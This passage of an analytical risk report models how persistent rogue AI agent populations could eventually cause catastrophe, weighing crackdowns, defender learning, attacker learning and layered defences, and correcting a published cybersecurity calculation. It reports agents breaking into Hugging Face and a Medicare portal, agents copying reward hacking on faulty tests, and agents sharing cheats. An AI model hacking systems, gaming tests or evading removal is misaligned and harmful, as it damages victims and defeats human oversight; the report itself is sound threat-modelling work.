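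Defenders can also find attackers through routine searches, before any attempt fails. If searches removed the population at an average rate of 0.5 times a year, and the attackers averaged 0.05 successes a year, S would again be 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. Under steady searches, slower attackers have a lower S, whereas if removal only follows failed attempts, S is the same however often they attack. An analyst who has already lowered the number of attempts to reflect how long groups survive would double-count the same removals by including them in c.

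### Crackdowns that only harden defences

Defenders may fail to find the attackers but still learn enough from an attempt to make the next one harder. Suppose that each failure cuts the next attempt's chance of success by 5%. The first attempt has a chance of 0.5%, the second 0.475%, and the hundredth only about 1 in 32,000. Added up over an endless series, these chances come to

0.5% / (1 − 0.95) = 10%

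The cumulative probability can't exceed that sum, and works out at about 9.5%. Half of it comes from the first 14 attempts.

This is almost the same as the result for a population-wide crackdown with a c of 5%, because the crackdown makes each further attempt 5% less likely to take place, while improved defences make it 5% less likely to work. As with crackdowns, the overall risk depends on how widely the response applies. If all possible targets share the improved defences, the limit of 10% applies to all groups together. If defenders improve only their protection against the method they have just seen, and 20 groups use 20 unrelated methods, the eventual chance of at least one success is more than 86%.

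There is a general condition behind these results. For independent attempts with chances p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × ...

If no single attempt is certain to succeed, the probability that every attempt fails, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)..., shrinks to zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + ... grows without limit. Eventual success is then certain. If the sum stays finite, the attackers may fail forever. When defences harden after each failure, the attempts are not strictly independent, but the same condition holds if each p is the probability of success given that all earlier attempts failed.

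Any constant p above zero satisfies the condition, so persistent attackers are certain to succeed eventually if their chances never decline, but not if their chances fall by a fixed percentage with each attempt. When chances decline more slowly than that, eventual success can be certain but too distant to matter in practice. For example, if the chance on the k-th attempt is 0.5% divided by k, the sum grows without limit, so success is certain eventually. But the cumulative probability is only 2.6% after 100 attempts, and reaching 50% would take about 10^60 attempts.

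The 10% limit also depends on defenders keeping every improvement. Suppose that between attempts they lose 5% of their accumulated improvements because budgets shrink or people stop following the new rules. The chance of success per attempt then settles at about 0.26% instead of falling towards zero, and the cumulative probability over 100 attempts is 25%. With enough attempts, the cumulative probability again approaches 100%. These losses can therefore undo most of the benefit even when each response is as strong as before.

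### Evidence from terrorist plots

The best figures on how often defenders stop a plot before an attack come from terrorism. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. Of these, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attempted or completed attack. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, reported a better record in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, with 39 foiled plots and only three that nobody foiled. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The Heritage Foundation counts Richard Reid, who boarded a plane with explosives in his shoes, as a foiled plotter, while Kaplan classes an attack that fails at that stage as an attempted attack.

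Neither figure is a value of c, because arrests that stop an attempt are already part of p, and c covers only what happens to the attackers afterwards. Both counts also leave out undiscovered plots, and Kaplan excludes plots that fizzled out.

Kaplan's data are consistent with local crackdowns, in which each arrest ends one plot and does not affect the others. Kaplan notes that most of the plotters were disaffected individuals who acted independently. The average plot lasted 270 days, and multiplying that by the rate at which new plots began gives about three active plots at any time. For the first eight years, the estimated number fluctuated around its average without a visible trend, even though most of the known plots ended in arrests. With so few plots, however, a moderate decline would be hard to see, and there might have been more plots without the arrests.

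*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010), an earlier paper by the same Yale operations analyst, models detection as a race between undercover officers and plotters. An officer who finds a plot stays with it until the arrests. The main example has 30 officers and 100 new plots a year, and an undetected plot leads to an attack after a year on average. At any time, about 15 officers are busy with plots they have already found. The other 15 together find any given plot at a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with a rate of one a year for the attack. They therefore detect 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of plots, and the remaining 40 plots a year end in attacks.

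The officers can become overloaded. Under Kaplan's equations, 200 plots a year would lead to about 112 attacks and 1,000 plots to about 885, because nearly every officer would be busy with a plot already found. Five times as many plots would therefore produce about eight times as many attacks. False leads make this worse by occupying officers who could be searching. For a rogue AI population, p may therefore rise with the rate of attempts. Automated monitoring would weaken the effect if defenders could add capacity as fast as attackers add attempts.

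Vigilance also becomes very expensive as the target share of prevented attacks rises. *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (Kaplan, 2013) gives formulas for the staff needed to reach a given target. With the figures from the example above, preventing 80% of attacks takes 60 officers, 90% takes about 113, and 99% takes more than 1,000. At 99%, almost all of the officers would be searching for an average of one undetected plot. A government would have to pay them for as long as new plots kept appearing, and would have less to show for the spending as prevention improved.

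### The response to the incidents of 2026

No comparable record exists for AI agents, but the incidents of 2026 show how long detection and disclosure can take. According to OpenAI, the agents that later broke into Hugging Face left their first unauthorised message on 12 May. The security alert that led the company to discover the attack came 68 days later, on 19 July. IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company admitted early signs "could have triggered an earlier response."

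By then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI connected the breach to its model on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Identifying the source took information that only the developer had, and a rogue population might have no developer with logs to check.

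A second case took longer. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity, but did not notify the agency in charge until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

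Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The email came 84 days after the breach. Attackers who make ten attempts a year would make about 2.3 in that time, which adds roughly one percentage point to the cumulative probability if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. At 100 attempts a year, they would make 23, with an 11% chance of at least one success. Slow disclosure is therefore a much more serious problem when attackers make frequent attempts.

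OpenAI responded by locking away the model's weights, delaying its most advanced training runs, restricting internet access in its research systems and putting more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. These measures amounted to a crackdown on the whole population of agents, which would be harder to carry out against agents beyond a developer's control.

Australia's government ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes plans for a new regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks. The recommendation on reporting, however, was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The review also raised the option of making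 it a crime to fail to prevent such an incident, but the government did not publish the review's findings. Legislation is due in 2027.

A duty to report would shorten delays like the one in June, and it could help outsiders identify an agent that had recently left a company's control. It would help less with agents that had been running elsewhere for years, because no company would be watching them.

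### Whether failures provoke an adequate response

In writing on AI safety, a *warning shot* is an event alarming enough to prompt action but less severe than the disaster it warns of. OpenAI used the phrase for the July incident. If warning shots do prompt action, weak but persistent attackers are less dangerous than the simple calculation implies, because each failure gives defenders another chance to act.

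One reason for optimism is that repeated failures give governments more occasions to respond. If each failure has a 5% chance of provoking a decisive response, 20 failures have a 64% chance of provoking at least one. Governments also find it easier to respond to an event than to a forecast, and measures that look politically impossible beforehand can pass quickly afterwards. Australia was already considering AI legislation before the Medicare breach, and the breach strengthened the case for it.

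Sceptics point out that many things have to go right for an attempt to lead to restraint. Somebody has to notice the attempt and recognise it as the work of AI agents. It has to shock people who did not already expect it, and early enough for a response to matter. Those people then have to want restraint, though they could equally decide they need more AI for defence. Somebody also has to have a workable plan ready. Even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments have done less to prepare for the next pandemic than many specialists think it warranted.

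The value of c can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of these stages. Suppose that defenders notice half of all failed attempts, correctly identify the attackers in half of those cases, and then have a 20% chance of removing the whole population. c is then 5%, which gives the cumulative probability of 9%. If they notice only one failure in ten, c falls to 1%, and the cumulative probability over 100 attempts rises to 26%. Noticing more attempts helps little, however, if the response after identification never works.

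Blaming the wrong attacker can be worse than identifying none. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that blamed a rival state for an AI agent's failed attack might start a conflict and leave the agents free to try again.

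Even when an event is correctly identified, people can disagree about what it means. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the Hugging Face incident would look in retrospect like "an inflection point in AI safety". *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* instead blames careless testing, as other sceptics did. People who accept the second account will probably ask for better-isolated tests, which would be a sensible response to the July incident but would not affect agents already running outside a developer's systems.

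The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and if each of the next ten incidents is only slightly worse than the last, people may get used to them, which could weaken responses further. Responses to successive failures are also not independent. A government that ignores ten failed attempts probably ignores such attempts in general, so the 64% above is too high unless something changes between failures.

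In most decades, the weak attackers in the running example fail 100 times without causing a catastrophe, so the world would have warnings but lack adequate responses to them. Some writers doubt that there would be any warning shots, because they expect AI systems to go almost directly from being too weak to frighten anyone to being too capable to fail, but they have attempts to take over the world in mind.

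### Whether a rogue population could be removed

A population-wide crackdown requires a way to remove the whole population. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. None looked reliable, and all carried serious risks.

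The most drastic option was to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Vermeer could not establish how much equipment would fail, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The second option, shutting down the internet, would be very difficult because the network has many redundant connections, and it would cut off essential services. The third option, specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system, is speculative, and those programs could also escape control.

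These findings apply to a much stronger opponent than the one in this report. Vermeer assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers and threatened humanity or the American government. Few governments would accept such damage to stop a population whose attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success. Vermeer also excluded local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres, although these would probably be part of any real strategy. A weak population that needs rented hardware and human helpers would be more vulnerable to these measures.

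Many participants in the RAND exercises thought that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. In their scenario, the agents had already spread through digital systems worldwide, so their pessimism applies to late detection and is little evidence about a small population found early. Participants also wanted a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down, and did not believe that the United States had one. That concern also applies to early detection. They noted that most people with the relevant AI expertise work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

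AI safety researchers have debated the same question about autonomous replication, in which AI agents earn money, obtain machines and run more copies of themselves. Some argue that the agents could be removed because a larger population leaves more traces, and authorities could restrict its access to computing power even if they could not stop it from making money. Others doubt this, arguing that computing hardware is spread across many countries with different rules, and that insurgencies and criminal hacker networks have survived large efforts to eliminate them.

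The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The doubters accept that the world could keep rogue agents away from most hardware, and that this would become easier over time. They claim only that eliminating every last group would be hard. If both sides are right, a small population will probably survive under constant pressure. Suppose that this pressure cuts the rate from ten attempts a year to one. The cumulative probability of catastrophe over ten years falls from 39% to 4.9%, a larger reduction than many attempts at complete removal would achieve. But it reaches 22% after 50 years, and the rate of attempts would rise again if the pressure ended.

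The estimate should therefore include uncertainty about whether removal is possible. Suppose that c is equally likely to be zero, because nobody can remove the population, or 10%. The average is still 5%, but the cumulative probability over 100 attempts is the average of 39% and 5%, or about 22%, instead of 9%. Most of the risk comes from the case in which crackdowns never work, so using the average c understates it. If 20 attempts then fail without leading to removal, the probability that the population can't be removed rises from 50% to 89%. Failures without removal are evidence of a lower c as well as a lower p, so a long run of failed attacks is less reassuring if the attackers are still there.

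## Adjusting for learning by attackers

Failed attempts can teach attackers as well as defenders. If they do, p rises from one attempt to the next. Suppose that p starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% with each attempt, so that the second attempt has a 0.51% chance of success. The chance on the k-th attempt is then

p_k = 0.5% × 1.02^(k − 1)

Growth this slow would be hard to notice from one attempt to the next, but it doubles p every 35 attempts, and the hundredth attempt has about a 3.6% chance of success. The probability that all 100 attempts fail is 21%, so the cumulative probability is 79%, compared with 39% without learning.

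The last 50 attempts account for nearly three quarters of the expected successes. If the first 50 all fail, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the last 50 succeeds, compared with 22% if p stays at 0.5%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be poor evidence that the next five will be safe.

Before making this adjustment, an analyst has to check whether the 0.5% describes the first attempt or the average over all attempts. In the running example it is the average over all 100 attempts, which already includes any learning. With that average and 2% growth, p would rise from 0.16% to 1.1%, and the cumulative probability would still be 39%. The adjustment to 79% is right only if the 0.5% describes the first attempt, for example because the analyst estimated it from the results of inexperienced attackers.

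### Three ways for p to rise

Growth of 2% per attempt can't continue forever, because p would reach 100% before the 270th attempt. Most learning curves flatten, since people usually find the easiest improvements first. Progress can also come all at once, when attackers solve the one step that had been stopping them. The table compares these possibilities, with figures chosen to give similar totals.

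| How p changes from 0.5% | p on the 100th attempt | Cumulative probability after 50 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| It grows by 2% per attempt | 3.6% | 35% | 79% |
| It approaches 1.5%, closing half the remaining gap every ten attempts | 1.5% | 46% | 74% |
| It jumps to 5% when attackers solve a missing step, with a 1% chance of this after each failure | 0.5% or 5% | 42% | 72% |

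When the curve flattens, more of the risk comes from the early attempts, so a crackdown halfway through the decade prevents less than it would under steady growth.

A sudden jump in p is the hardest to foresee. Until it happens, the attackers fail just as they would with a constant p of 0.5%, and nothing in the results shows how close they are to solving the missing step. The cumulative probability is also easy to miscalculate. Averaging p over all the possible dates of the jump, and then treating the attempts as independent, would give 89% instead of 72%. The 89% figure is too high because the attempts all depend on another shared unknown, which is when the attackers will find the missing step. There is a 37% chance that even 99 failures would not reveal it.

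### Evidence from violent groups

Research on learning by violent groups mostly measures how often they attack. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq province by province. They recorded each day on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the gaps between those days. In many provinces the gaps shortened along a curve familiar from manufacturing, where workers get faster with practice:

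n-th gap = first gap × n^(−b)

The exponent b varied widely between provinces but centred roughly on 0.5. At that value, a first gap of 100 days shrinks to 50 days by the fourth gap and to 10 days by the hundredth. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports that the version published in *Science* added suicide bombings and 3,143 other attacks from 1968 to 2008. Neil Johnson, the physicist who led the work, told the magazine that even terrorists improve with practice.

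The curve does not show that p rose. Fatal days become four times as frequent whether insurgents plant four times as many bombs or each bomb is four times as likely to kill a soldier. Johnson and colleagues left out attacks that killed no soldiers, because these happened almost every day, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, compares the study's 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan with the at least 21,000 bombs that troops found or insurgents detonated there. In Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. By this measure between 1% and 2% of bombs killed a soldier, but totals for a whole war don't show whether that share was rising.

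The curve also did not fit everywhere. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to produce one, so the analysis left out places where the insurgents never mounted a sustained campaign. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar acceleration among 910 terrorist groups worldwide. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. In the final version of the paper, they instead attribute this mainly to growth. Attacks attract recruits, the recruits form new cells, and the cells work in parallel, so the group attacks more often even if no cell gets faster. A simulation with growth and no learning produced almost the same curve as the data.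 Selection may also explain some of the acceleration, because only 23% of the groups went beyond ten attacks, and those that were fast from the start were the most likely to get that far.

Experience made no measurable difference to how many people an attack killed. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 of them killed 5.1. Clauset and Gleditsch conclude that experienced groups are more dangerous because they attack more often. If the same is true of attempts at a catastrophe, experience raises n but doesn't change p. But few of these groups were trying to kill thousands of people. The averages also cover only attacks that killed someone, so they might not reflect a fall in the share of attacks that failed outright.

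A rise in n can greatly increase the cumulative probability even if p stays constant. Suppose a population waits a year between its first two attempts and the gaps then shrink with a b of 0.5. It would make about 33 attempts in ten years, compared with 11 if the gaps stayed at a year. With p at 0.5%, the cumulative probability would be 15% instead of 5%. Clauset and Gleditsch's data fit a b of about 1, which would give more than 12,000 attempts in the same period. No group could keep that up, and Clauset and Gleditsch expect the acceleration to stop once a group is large.

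They also argue that terrorism is hard to mass-produce because people have to plan each attack, and that this will probably remain true even for cyberterrorism "without advances in general artificial intelligence". A rogue population would be such an advance. It could add planners by running more copies, although the supply of money and human helpers would still limit the number of attempts.

### Groups that improve and groups that do not

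*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring p. It compared scientists applying for grants, founders of companies and terrorist groups. The terrorism data covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 groups between 1970 and 2017, and an attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person.

Groups' failed attacks improved over time, which would not happen if success were pure luck. In a run of failures, the second-to-last attack typically wounded more people than the first. But not every group learned steadily, because that would make long runs of failure rare, and they were more common than even pure luck would predict.

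Yin and colleagues explain this by a split between groups that improve and groups that stagnate. Both kinds were about equally effective in their first attacks. By the second attack, the groups that would eventually kill someone had improved, and the gaps between their attacks then grew shorter. The other groups failed about as many times before giving up but showed neither change, so repeated attempts alone were not enough to produce learning.

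Their model offers a possible reason. In it, an attack is a set of components, such as a plan or a piece of equipment. For each component, a group either reuses the best version from its last few attempts or tries something new. A group that draws on too few past attempts keeps losing its good versions and stagnates. Once it draws on slightly more than a critical number, it improves continually, and drawing on even more makes little further difference.

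AI agents with complete records should easily remember enough of their past attempts. But the model applies only if a group knows which version of each component was best, and that may be much harder to find out than what it did last time. The evidence is also limited because killing one person is far easier than causing a catastrophe, and because Yin and colleagues sorted the groups by their eventual results, which can make improvement look more systematic than it was.

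An analyst who can't tell which kind of group a rogue population would resemble can average the two cases. If p is equally likely to stay at 0.5% or to grow from there by 2% per attempt, the cumulative probability is 59%.

### What a lesson needs

*Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 study by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, breaks learning by terrorist groups into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it and storing it. A failed attempt raises p only if a person or record survives it, the attackers work out why it failed, and the lesson reaches whoever tries next. Suppose the chances of these are 80%, 25% and 50%, so that one failure in ten produces a useful lesson. If each lesson raises p by a fifth, p grows by an average of 2% per attempt.

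AI agents have a clear advantage in surviving failed attacks, because losing one copy leaves the rest. But running a model does not normally change its weights, so a new copy starts with no memory of earlier attempts. To learn from them, the copy has to read notes about them, or the agents have to retrain the model, which takes computing power they may not have.

A crackdown that removes all the attackers and their notes also ends their learning. If each failure has a 5% chance of causing such a crackdown, 2% growth in p per attempt raises the cumulative probability of catastrophe only from 9% to about 13%, because few campaigns last long enough for p to become high.

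Working out why an attempt failed is probably the hardest part of learning from it. When nearly every attempt fails, attackers learn very little from final results alone. If a new method doubled p from 0.5% to 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 attempts in a row all failed, compared with 61% under the old method, so even a long record could not reliably show that the change had helped. Attackers need signs of partial progress, such as knowing which step went wrong. They can often get these from software, but in physical work they may have only a helper's unreliable account. They also learn nothing about later steps from an attempt that stops at an early one.

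How widely attackers share lessons can matter as much as how good the lessons are. Suppose 20 groups make five attempts each, and the chance of success grows by 2% with each attempt a group learns from. If the groups don't share lessons, the cumulative probability is only 41%, because each group has at most four earlier attempts to learn from. If every group learns from every failure, it is 79%. But the contact this requires also helps a crackdown spread from group to group, and it may pass a mistaken lesson to all of them.

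### What spreads between AI agents

AI agents can pick up behaviour from one another quickly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed and only forbidden cheating could pass. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

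These results concern willingness much more than skill. A third of the agents in the team experiment cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, so many of them could already do it. Seeing an example may also have taught agents some of the method. Showing agents who worked alone a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But writing a few lines of code that return an expected answer is far easier than any step at which attackers fail when trying to cause mass deaths. The experiments did not measure whether agents gained abilities they had lacked.

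Vaid's findings are therefore relevant to estimating motive and the number of attempts. If a few agents in a population aimed at mass death, others might adopt the aim by working alongside them. This is uncertain because models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents also cut the share of cheaters in the networks after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

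The behaviour also did not last well. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time, hardly more than those with an empty record. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A population that relied on notes might have similar trouble passing on a habit, although agents that wrote notes to teach a method could do better.

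The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their ways of cheating, which is stronger evidence that useful methods can spread. But they had the best conditions for learning, because their task was entirely digital and they could test each idea immediately.

### Improvement that comes with time

p can also rise when nobody makes any attempts, because AI models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They used it to estimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and got a figure of about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the computing power they needed a year earlier.

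A population without frontier computing power could improve without training its own models, by switching to a better open model whenever a company released one. The improvement could be abrupt, as when one generation of OpenAI's models always failed a UK cybersecurity test and the next always passed.

A sixfold gain in efficiency may not raise p sixfold, because the rise depends on whether the attackers fail for lack of something that a better model supplies. Nobody has measured that for attacks of this kind. Even if p grew only in proportion to the tenth root of efficiency, it would rise by about 20% a year. That is close to 2% growth per attempt at ten attempts a year, so it would have nearly the same effect on the running example.

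The two kinds of growth give different results when attempts are rare. At one attempt a year, learning of 2% per attempt raises the ten-year probability only from 4.9% to 5.3%. If p instead rises by 22% a year regardless of what the attackers do, the probability is 13%. Preventing attempts stops only the first kind of growth, so attackers whom defenders have kept from attacking for years may have a higher p when they resume.

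Attackers who improve with time also gain by waiting. With growth of 22% a year, ten attempts have a 4.9% chance of at least one success if made at the start of the decade, and a 26% chance if made at the start of the tenth year.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders also learn from failed attempts, and they can use better models, so p rises only if attackers gain more. Suppose that after each failure, attackers learn enough to raise p by 2% and defenders learn enough to cut it by 5%. Then p falls by about 3% per attempt, and the cumulative probability over 100 attempts is 14%. But defenders may miss some failures, while attackers know about all of their own. If defenders notice only one attempt in five, p grows by about 1% per attempt on average, and the cumulative probability is 57%. Whether repeated failure makes attackers more or less dangerous can therefore depend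 on how many attempts defenders detect.

Johnson and colleagues model such a contest as a race in which a small, quick insurgency sometimes gets ahead of a large, slow army. The insurgents' lead changes like a running count of coin tosses, and the gaps between fatal days shorten as the lead grows. About half of such races leave the army ahead, which they say explains why many provinces saw few fatal days. Clauset and Gleditsch object that nothing ties the abstract race to real events, whereas fighters can be counted. The objection seems right, but the data do show that escalation is not inevitable. Besides the reversal in Iraq, the published study found that the rate of fatal attacks held steady in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul.

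Whether p rises as rogue AIs improve probably depends on what makes their attempts fail. If the main obstacle is defenders, as in breaking into a well-guarded network, only the difference in ability between the two sides matters. Defenders with frontier models would keep their lead as long as they used those models and repaired the weaknesses they found. A population of rogue AIs that trailed the frontier by a fixed distance could then improve every year without its p rising.

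Some obstacles don't get harder when defenders improve. A better model makes a technical problem easier for attackers to solve, even if defenders have a better model still. The earlier example split p into a 50% chance of knowing what to do, a 5% chance of succeeding at the practical work and a 20% chance for the rest. If better models and machines eventually raised the first two to 100%, p would rise from 0.5% to 20%. To bring p back to 0.5%, defenders would have to cut the last figure from 20% to 0.5%.

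For weak agents, improvement over time seems more dangerous than learning from attempts, at least for attacks that now fail for lack of knowledge or practical skill. Learning from attempts requires a long series of failures, which gives defenders many chances to notice and respond. A better open model could raise p for every group that downloads it, without any earlier failures.

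## Combining the factors in one estimate

Shared causes of failure, crackdowns and learning all affect the same series of attempts, so an analyst can't estimate their effects separately and add them up. For instance, a crackdown that ends the attacks also ends the attackers' learning. A published cybersecurity model combines several of these factors, and an error in its main example shows how easily a combined estimate can go wrong.

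### Many attackers against layered defences

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines whether several layers of defence can protect a computer system from huge numbers of AI agents. Automated attacks today mostly repeat one technique, so they typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. Lohn considers what would change if AI agents could devise a different attack each time or learn from their failures.

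In the simplest case, the attempts are independent and an attempt gets through only if every layer fails. Lohn uses p for the chance that a single layer fails, n for the number of layers and N for the number of attempts. If the layers also fail independently, one attempt gets through with probability p^n, and

P(at least one attempt gets through) = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If an attack must get through n independent layers that each fail with probability p, each attempt succeeds with probability p^n, and the chance of at least one breach in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p^n)^k. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. Twenty-five such layers keep it below 0.1% against a million attempts, so two and a half times as many layers can offset a 200,000-fold increase in attempts.

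In the running example, an extra safeguard that fails half the time, independently of everything else, halves the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe. Three such safeguards would lower the cumulative probability from 39% to 6%. If the attackers made 1,000 attempts instead of 100, four such safeguards would more than make up for the increase.

In Lohn's second case, no layer has to hold. Each one only has to slow the attackers down while defenders look for them. If defenders detect attackers at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to overcome, an attacker gets past one layer undetected with probability e^(−λτ) and past all n with probability e^(−λτn). The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is then

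1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

When λτ is 1, 21 layers keep this below 0.1% against a million attacks, and 35 layers do so against a trillion.

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, λτ stays the same. The attackers fit more attacks into the same period, but one additional layer more than offsets a doubling in the number of attacks. The result is much more sensitive to relative speed. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ falls to 0.5, and the 21 layers that were nearly certain to hold against a million attacks become nearly certain to fail.

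Lohn's third case is closest to a population of persistent agents. In it, an attacker who has broken a layer can get past it every time after that, until defenders discover the attacker and repair everything. Without detection, extra layers would help little. If each layer stopped only the first try, the attacker would break through 15 layers in 30 tries. Extra layers help mainly by forcing the attacker to make more tries, each of which might lead to discovery.

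### Checking Lohn's example

Lohn illustrates the third case with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 tries to break, so p is 5%. Defenders also detect 5% of tries. Nineteen of the 20 tries fail, so an average attacker makes 15 × 19 = 285 failed tries. The chance that defenders detect none of them is 0.95^285, about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is 4.4%, which Lohn gives as "less than 5%".

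This calculation treats every attacker as if it needed the average number of tries. Some need far fewer, and they are the ones most likely to get through. An attacker that fails 100 times before succeeding has a 0.6% chance of staying undetected, about 13,000 times the chance for one that fails 285 times.

The correct calculation averages over lucky and unlucky attackers. Let u be the chance that a failed try goes undetected, here 95%, and let R be the chance that an attacker breaks one layer before defenders notice. Each layer is a race between success and removal, so the formula from the crackdown adjustment applies, with u in place of 1 − c:

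R = p / (1 − (1 − p)u)

With Lohn's figures, R is 0.05/0.0975, or 51%. An attacker's chance of getting through all 15 layers is 0.513^15, or about 1 in 22,400. Among 100,000 attackers, an average of 4.5 would succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

Lohn counts only failed attempts as chances for detection. If successful attempts can also reveal the attacker, the figure is 87%, still far above 5%. Lohn (2026), a later version of the paper, repeats the formula and the example.

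The table shows what happens when defenders double one of their three advantages.

| Defences against 100,000 attackers | Using the average number of tries | Averaging over lucky and unlucky attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 20 tries per layer, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| 40 tries per layer | about 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 10% detection | about 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

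Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Each additional layer cuts an attacker's chance of success roughly in half, so defenders can offset ten times as many attackers by adding three or four layers. But bringing the chance of a breach below 5% takes 22 layers, not 15. Lohn's advice treats the three improvements as nearly interchangeable, whereas after the correction, doubling the number of layers is about 50 times as effective as either of the others.

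Lohn knew that averages can mislead. Lohn's paper shows that two layers with failure chances of 1% and 3% take more tries to break than two layers at 2%, so assuming equal layers does not overstate the defenders' security. The paper does not similarly account for luck, which favours the attackers.

### Layers that fail together

All these results assume that the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten AI safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures were independent. If one flaw could defeat all ten, that chance could be as high as 10%.

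Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured something similar in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeating a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program separately and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues ran 48 of the agents' programs through a million tests. At least two programs failed in 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

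Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131, about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. A series of layers works differently from a majority vote, but both are less effective when their parts tend to fail together.

The danger is greater when defenders use similar AI models for every layer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes software that AI models write, protect and test, and warns of defects that none of these stages is well placed to notice. It says that layered protection, usually called defence in depth, relies on the layers being independent.

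Even a very unlikely shared flaw can account for most of the risk when there are many attackers. Suppose that each of Lohn's 100,000 attackers has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw that defeats all 30 layers at once. The chance that at least one finds it is 9.5%, compared with the 0.02% risk calculated without such a flaw. Adding more layers of the same kind would not reduce that 9.5%. With a million attackers, the chance would be 63%.

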